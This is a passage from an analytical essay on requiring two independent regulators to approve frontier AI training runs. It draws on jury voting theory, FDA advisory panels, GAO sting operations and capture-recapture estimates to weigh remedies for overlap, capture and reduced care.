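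In this example, regulators with a tolerance of one in ten or less would not loosen their standards. They think a dangerous run does at least nine times as much harm as a safe run does good, the same factor of nine as in the previous calculation. Regulators loosen their standards when a second veto blocks too much by their own values. This loosening would be a serious problem for governments that fear dangerous runs more than their regulators do.

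The argument depends on the demanding assumption that officials care more about the outcome than about their own record, trust that the other regulator's approval rests on separate evidence, and work out what that approval implies. An official who expects an inquiry after an accident may prefer to refuse, whatever the other regulator decides.

Laboratory juries do loosen their standards, though usually by less than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put participants in groups of three or six. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The groups still made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer expected. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (2015),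 Li and Suzuki found that participants still voted strategically when they were not told how reliable their information was, a position regulators would also be in.

Whether people voted at once or in turn made a large difference in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (2022), by Anderson, Holt and colleagues, which used juries of up to twelve. The experimenters rolled a die to choose between a cup of mostly red balls and a cup of mostly blue ones. Each participant privately drew a ball, which matched the cup's majority color three times in four, and the group then voted on which cup it was. Red stood for guilt, and a wrong red verdict cost the participants twice as much as a wrong blue one. Theory predicted that people who drew blue would vote red 72% of the time under a unanimity rule. They did so 19% of the time when everybody voted at once and 56% when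 they voted in turn and could see earlier votes.

In one round, the cup was blue and eight of the twelve participants drew blue, including the first four to vote, yet all twelve voted red. Someone who saw only the unanimous verdict would not have known that most of the evidence pointed the other way. When participants voted all at once, there were no wrongful convictions in 60 rounds because there were no convictions at all, even in the 21 rounds when the cup was red.

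A jury of twelve also exaggerates the pressure on two regulators, because eleven other votes are far stronger evidence than one. Regulators can also exchange evidence, whereas jurors in the basic model cannot talk. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by allowing for communication and for mistrials. His 1997 working paper identifies general conditions under which jurors vote honestly in both cases, and shows that unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule. A refusal under dual approval is more like a mistrial than an acquittal, because the developer can come back with a better application. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to encourage discussion as much as some people had thought.

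### When one regulator gives way

The idea that duplication in government can be worth its cost goes back at least to the political scientist Martin Landau, whose 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* defended it as a source of reliability. Jonathan Bendor took up the subject in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*. Blanken and Lepore draw on both and extend the reasoning to political loyalty, where the fear is that a unit will fail on purpose.

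A regulator is captured when it has come to serve the industry or politicians who press it for approvals. A captured regulator approves a dangerous run even if its staff have found the danger, so a larger budget does not help. Suppose each regulator has a 10% chance of being captured, and keep the other numbers from the split-budget example. One regulator with the whole budget now misses 18.8% of dangerous runs, and even an unlimited budget would only reduce that to 14.5%. Two regulators with half the budget each and independent chances of capture miss 13.6%, fewer than the one with unlimited money, even if they use identical methods and so have the same technical blind spot. If their blind spots are independent too, they miss 11.3%.

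How well a second regulator protects against outside pressure depends on whether that pressure reaches the two separately. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models a court in which one power that wants a conviction may control all the judges. A captured court always convicts, so its agreement is little evidence of guilt. The paper uses this to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a unanimous conviction in a capital case freed the accused. That rule makes no sense for two judges, according to the paper's proof, but agreement between two still loses much of its value. Two free regulators who are each right 90% of the time would both approve a safe run 81 times as often as a dangerous one. If there is a 5% chance that one power controls both and makes them approve every run, the ratio falls to about 14. In 2026, the US reportedly asked developers to hold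 back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which shows how one government might put pressure on two reviewers.

The early Soviet army used dual approval for a similar purpose. The Bolsheviks did not trust their professional officers, so they appointed political commissars to countersign orders, which were invalid without the second signature. According to the historian Seweryn Bialer, whom Blanken and Lepore quote, the leadership never settled how to reconcile this control with the commanders' need for authority and freedom of action.

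A second regulator can also help a government judge the first. Blanken and Lepore describe how the United States founded the Lawrence Livermore laboratory to compete with Los Alamos on nuclear weapons. When the navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, Los Alamos said it could not be done. Livermore promised one within five years, and the navy tested it in 1962. Politicians who could not follow the physics could see which laboratory had delivered. Regulators' work is harder to judge, because a training run can cause no accident even after a careless review. But if one regulator reported a danger that the other had missed, the government could at least ask why.

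Dual approval makes it easier to block a training run for political reasons. Dewan's court faces pressure only towards conviction, whereas some governments would want an AI regulator to refuse approval. A country that wanted to slow a rival's developers would need to influence only one of the two regulators. If each had an independent 10% chance of coming under such influence, 19% of safe runs would face a politically motivated veto, compared with 10% under a single regulator.

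## How can two regulators be kept independent and careful?

A second approval helps most when the two regulators overlook different dangers and neither leaves the work to the other. Designers have five main remedies, each with a drawback. Hardly any of the evidence for them comes from regulators who review the same cases.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each authority records its judgment before seeing the other's | Overlap | Experts pool their knowledge later |
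| Each authority has its own access and runs its own tests | Overlap | Duplicated work, more copies of secrets |
| Officials sign, give reasons and answer for their own misses | Care | Refusals out of self-protection |
| An outside body plants flawed applications | Care | Reviewers' time |
| The authorities compare the flaws each of them found | Neither, but it helps to show what both missed | False reassurance |

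### Recording a judgment before conferring

Second checkers can do worse when they already know the first checker's conclusion, as with the nurses' primed checks. Each regulator could therefore write down its judgment before seeing the other's. The best evidence on this comes from the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts who vote on whether to recommend a new drug or device. Until 2007, members voted in turn, each explaining their vote aloud. The FDA then had everyone vote at the same time and explain afterwards.

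*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016, before and after the change. About 45% of votes were unanimous under the old procedure and 26% under the new one, so some members had evidently been following earlier voters. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimates that around half the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that they did so in 9% of the votes cast in turn.

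According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, more than half of the fall in unanimity after votes were hidden came from a change in the discussions before the vote, so reduced copying was probably not the main reason. Members covered a wider range of topics, shared the speaking time more evenly and put more of their questions to one another. A member who cannot wait to see how the others vote has more reason to find out beforehand what they know. Hiding the votes therefore seems to have improved care as well as independence.

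The drugs that committees recommended were also less likely to have problems after approval under the new procedure. Of the drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons under the old procedure, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the most prominent kind of safety notice, 14 of 43 later had to carry one under the old procedure, compared with 6 of 68 under the new one. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so the improvement did not come from turning more drugs down. But other things also changed at the FDA over those years, including its rules on conflicts of interest, and there had been less time for problems with the later drugs to appear. When the analysis adjusts for time on the market, only the fall in new boxed warnings is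 statistically significant.

The FDA's experts talked before they voted, so their record does not support keeping two authorities apart until the end. Separation can do harm when each authority has only part of the evidence of a danger. The national regulator might know that a developer's last model gained an ability earlier than forecast, while the international body knows that a developer elsewhere saw the same ability improve sharply at the scale now proposed. Either fact alone might not justify a refusal, but the two together could. Groups also tend to discuss what all their members already know and leave out what only one of them knows. A sensible procedure would have each authority write down its provisional judgment and a list of concerns, exchange them on the same day, confer, and then make a final decision without seeing the other's.

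Exchanging lists simultaneously also means that neither regulator has to speak first. Speaking order seems to matter even when people vote at the same time. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined FDA panel meetings on heart devices and found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, whether they voted in turn or all at once. Copying earlier speakers would have put them in the minority less often. But the analysis covered only meetings with a dissenting minority, so it left out any in which copying had led to a unanimous vote.

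Conferring can also lead an authority to drop a valid objection. Suppose that each authority misses 10% of dangerous runs, independently. Both then miss 1% of them, and exactly one objects to another 18%. If the lone objector gives in one time in five, an extra 3.6% of dangerous runs start. Discussion can't make up for that, because it could catch at most the 1% that both missed. If their mistakes are correlated, with ρ at 0.5, both miss 5.5% and exactly one objects to 9%. Giving in one time in five then adds 1.8 percentage points, so discussion would have to uncover about a third of the dangers that both had missed to offset this. The rules should therefore make objections easy to add and hard to drop. For example, they could require an authority that withdraws an objection to state in writing what new evidence answered it.

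### Separate access and separate tests

Separate judgments are of limited use if both rest on the same safety case. The second remedy is to give each authority its own right to examine the developer's models, records and premises, using its own staff and methods.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested how much it matters whether officials check for themselves. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies and applied for licences to hold radioactive material. They leased vacant premises for each and did nothing to make them look like working businesses. In two cases, officials inspected the site and their scrutiny stopped the application. In the third, the official accepted the company's assurances, and the investigators got a licence. They then secured commitments from sellers for enough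 material, in total, to interest someone building a dirty bomb, which uses explosives to scatter radioactive material.

Three applications are too few to estimate a success rate. But a second official who read only the paperwork would probably not have noticed that the companies were fake. The third case also shows that a right of entry is useless if the visitor does not check the applicant's claims.

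For AI, the right would have to cover earlier models and partly trained checkpoints. An international body's rules could require it to refuse any run whose developer or government has withheld evidence it asked for. This would be meant to help the body withstand the kind of government pressure that reportedly delayed Britain's access to new models in 2026.

This remedy costs the most money. The two authorities could save some of it by sharing plain facts, such as how many chips the developer will use, while each makes its own judgments, such as the forecast of the new model's abilities. Each would still have to spot-check the shared facts, since an error in them would mislead both. Dividing the subjects, with one authority testing for cyberattack abilities and the other for biological ones, would also save money but would be less safe, because only one authority would examine each danger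 and the joint miss rate would return to the 10% of a single reviewer.

The shortage of experts may limit regulators more than a lack of money does. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that even California, home to most of the leading developers, will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

The extra risk of theft could also cancel the benefit of a second authority. In the earlier scenario, with two dangerous runs a year, 10% miss rates and ρ at 0.5, the second approval stops about 0.09 dangerous runs a year, or one every 11 years. If copying model weights to a second site raised the yearly chance of theft by nine percentage points, and a theft did as much harm as a dangerous run, there would be no net benefit. Having staff work only on the developer's premises would avoid most of that risk, but they would depend on the developer's computers and need a way to confirm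 that they were testing the right model.

### A legal model from the EU

The EU's AI Act already requires two separate confirmations for certain AI systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced in Blue Note Logic's compliance guide, nobody may act on a match until two or more people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, and each of them must have the skills, the training and the authority to do so.

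Drafters of a dual approval rule could borrow three things from this. Both people must confirm, so either one can block action. The word "separately" rules out a second person who merely countersigns. Each person must also have authority as well as competence, so a junior employee who cannot say no would not count.

The rule is a limited safeguard because it does not require the two people to work for different organisations or to look at anything beyond the same two pictures. It also covers a narrow set of uses. European Commission guidance excludes systems that check faces at a stadium entrance against a list of banned people, because visitors actively step in front of the camera. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt wherever EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, although a false match could do great harm in their work. Governments would probably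 want a similar exemption from dual approval for their own military models.

Comparing two faces is also much easier than forecasting what an untrained model will do. The wording of Article 14(5) is useful, but the rule is too new to provide evidence that separate verification works.

### Making each authority answer for its own misses

Two authorities that judge and test separately are still tempted to rely on each other. In the effort model, when two reviewers each have s = 0.9, each one's miss rate rises from 10% to 53%. A penalty could restore their care if it applied to each authority's own misses, including those where the other authority caught the danger.

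Call the penalty P. The first reviewer now minimises

L(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) + P(1 − q₁) + ½kq₁²

A little more care reduces this reviewer's expected loss at a rate of L(1 − q₂) + P, whereas for a lone reviewer the rate is L. If the other reviewer catches a share s of dangers, the two rates are equal when

L(1 − s) + P = L, so P = sL.

Two reviewers therefore return to solo effort when the penalty for one's own miss equals s times the shared loss. At s = 0.9 that is 90% of the loss. The second reviewer removes 90% of the reason to take care, and the penalty has to replace all of it. Smaller penalties help less:

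| Penalty, as a share of the shared loss | Miss rate of each reviewer | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 28% |
| 25% | 41% | 17% |
| 44% | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |

If the penalty is below about 44% of the loss, the two reviewers together still miss more than a single reviewer would. The last column also assumes that their errors are independent. With ρ at 0.5, their combined miss rate could not fall below 5.5%.

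The same penalty would stop regulators from loosening their standards as jurors may under a unanimity rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, a regulator with a tolerance of one in five did better to approve runs despite a warning sign, because only 9 dangerous runs then started, along with 81 safe ones. At that tolerance, a dangerous run does four times as much harm as a safe run does good, so the harm was 36 units and the gain was 81. Suppose the regulator is also penalized 90% of a dangerous run's harm for each of the 90 dangerous runs it approves, including the 81 that the other regulator stops. This adds 324 units to the 36, so the regulator does better to refuse.

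It is hard to establish that an authority missed something, because when one authority approves a run and the other refuses it, the run does not happen and nobody sees who was right. In the same example, if each authority refuses whenever it sees a warning sign, the two disagree about 180 of the 1,000 runs, and only 18 of those are dangerous. A government that punished the approving authority after every disagreement would be wrong nine times out of ten. It would instead need a panel to review the reasons each side gave, which is the main practical argument for making named officials write them down. If only a third of misses were discovered, the penalty would also have to be three times as large, or 2.7 times the shared loss.

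Research on accountability supports only part of this. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine laboratory experiments comparing people who had to answer for their results with people who had to justify how they reached them. Neither group did better overall. People who answered for results did better on more complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and people who answered for their process did better on simple tasks, by almost a full standard deviation. Reviewing a safety case is complex, so these findings favour judging a regulator partly by the problems it missed.

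That support is thin. The results varied widely even within each group of tasks, and the most complex tasks scored only three out of nine for complexity. The participants listed for the nine experiments add up to 1,362, not the stated 1,080, and two unrelated experiments have identical group sizes, so one entry is probably a mistake. All nine experiments took place in laboratories, mostly with undergraduates, and none tested whether a penalty stops people from relying on a partner. *We Hold Ourselves Accountable* predicts that people who feel obliged to their teammates will loaf less, but two regulators who felt obliged to each other might also be slower to object.

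Officials who are held accountable for approving dangerous runs may protect themselves by refusing too many. In the example with 1,000 runs, 820 show no warning sign, and 10 of those are dangerous. A regulator that accepted only a risk below one in 82 would refuse even the runs with no warning sign, and so would approve nothing. A penalty of sL should not make a regulator that cautious, because it restores only the incentive that a lone reviewer already has. Public anger after an accident could make it more cautious than the penalty would.

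There seems to be no good measurement of this effect in regulators. The nearest evidence comes from the *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* experiments, in which people screened job applicants. Two forms of accountability both prevented discrimination against women and African-American applicants, but the one that gave screeners less freedom also produced a bias against white men, and screeners under it felt less trusted. The difference came from what the screeners were held accountable for, which suggests that a regulator judged only on dangerous approvals would overcorrect and block safe runs. Its record should also count the safe runs it blocked, where they can be identified.

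Punishing unavoidable errors could also do harm. *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity* warns that holding people accountable for outcomes they could not control can lead to stress, poor communication and lower performance. An authority should not be penalized for missing a danger that no evidence available at the time would have shown. The written reasons would help a panel distinguish such a case from carelessness.

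### Planting applications with known flaws

A government could avoid much of the argument over which regulator missed which flaw by submitting some applications whose flaws it already knows. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of real luggage, gives screeners feedback and records their detection rate. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to take extra training.

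The added pictures also make threats less rare. This helps because people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Regulators who go for years without finding a dangerous application could also become more likely to miss one.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students looked for a T among 11 similar-looking Ls, and the T appeared in only 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms.

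In later experiments in the series, the students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the planted trials. Eye-tracking showed that planted targets drew people's attention to things that looked like them, but did not make them inspect more of the display. Feedback seemed to matter less than the impression that such targets were common.

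If this carries over from letters to safety cases, planted applications would make regulators better at finding the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant, but little better at finding others. Using the same planted dangers for both regulators could also increase the overlap between them, because both would learn to look in the same places. A separate team should therefore write the planted applications for each regulator.

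Fake applications have also exposed weak reviewers. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how the agency invented a medical device and sent a plan to test it on people to three ethics review boards, which decide whether such trials may go ahead. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant risk. One board approved the trial, calling the device "probably very safe". It had not checked GAO's information, which included a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The other two boards rejected the trial as unsafe, and Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that one reviewer called it the riskiest thing they had seen while on the board. The board that approved the trial announced that it would close.

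All three boards received the same kind of paperwork, but only one made the mistake of approving the trial. Requiring approval from any two of them would have stopped it. But the board that failed had accepted a false claim about another regulator's decision, and under dual approval regulators would always be tempted to rely on such claims.

GAO has repeatedly tested the controls on radioactive materials. In 2007 its investigators got a genuine licence and altered it to arrange larger purchases. After GAO's 2016 test with three fictitious companies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued guidance in 2019 that requires a visit to every unknown applicant. GAO later used a forged licence and still got invoices from two sellers. According to the NRC, GAO also set up five shell companies from 2020 onwards to check whether earlier gaps had closed. Stings like these find problems that would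 not show up in ordinary records, but the regulator has to fix them. GAO lists two of its three 2016 recommendations as still open.

Regulators would recognize a fake AI developer, because only a few companies can afford a frontier run. Some real developers would have to agree to put flaws into otherwise genuine safety cases, such as an understated forecast or a testing plan that leaves an internet connection open. An independent auditor would keep a sealed list of these flaws and reveal it before any run could start, so that any the regulators missed could be fixed first.

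Such tests can measure how often an authority misses dangers, which its record cannot. If an authority caught 29 planted dangers in a row, its miss rate for dangers of that kind would be below 10%, with 95% confidence. At six tests a year, that would take about five years. Giving both authorities the same 100 planted flaws would also give a rough measure of how much their errors overlap. If each missed about 10, both would miss about one of the same flaws if their errors were independent, and five or six if the correlation between their errors (ρ) were 0.5. Using the same flaws conflicts with the advice to give each authority different practice cases, but the government could keep the shared set for measurement and give no feedback on it. The tests would take weeks of scarce reviewers' time on problems that somebody has already solved.

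### Estimating what both missed

Two authorities that work separately can learn something from how much their findings agree. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers apply the same method to two people who inspect a document for defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, set out the calculation, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

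estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose the national regulator finds 20 flaws in a safety case and the international body finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The international body found half of the national regulator's 20 flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is 30. The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain unfound. Chapman's correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total only slightly, to 29.5.

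This works only if the flaws one authority finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. If some flaws are easier for both, each authority finds mostly those, so the overlap grows and the estimate falls. Suppose a safety case has 60 flaws, half easy and half hard, and each authority finds an easy one with probability 0.6 and a hard one with probability 0.1. Each finds about 21, with about 11 in common. The estimate is then about 40 flaws in total, with 9 unseen, but the safety case actually has 60, with about 29 unseen. Flaws that neither authority could find don't affect the lists, so the estimate would be the same whether there were 5 of them or 500.

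The error follows from the variance in difficulty that made two reviewers miss the same dangerous runs. If p is the average chance that an authority finds a flaw, and Var is the variance of that chance between flaws, then on average, roughly,

estimated total = true total × p² / (p² + Var)

In the example, p is 0.35 and Var is 0.0625, so the estimate is two thirds of the true total. The more blind spots the authorities share, the lower the estimate is and the more reassuring it looks.

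Tests of the method support this. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more favourable. They simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and defects, 1,000 times each, and judged the method by whether it led to the right decision about reinspecting a document. Chapman's version did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

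A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, and the organisation wants them to find at least 57%. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, and the document passes, which is correct because the inspectors have found 67% of the defects. But in the example with 60 flaws, the regulators have found about 31, or 52%, while the estimate would put the share at 78%. Regulators using the 57% threshold would stop looking too soon.

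The authorities should therefore treat a high estimate of unseen flaws as a good reason to send the application back, but they should not treat a large overlap between their lists as a reason to approve it. If they found 20 and 15 flaws with just 3 in common, for example, the estimate would be 100 flaws in total, 68 of them unseen. They would also have to compare the lists they made before conferring, because two lists drawn up together would match perfectly and the estimate of unseen flaws would be zero.
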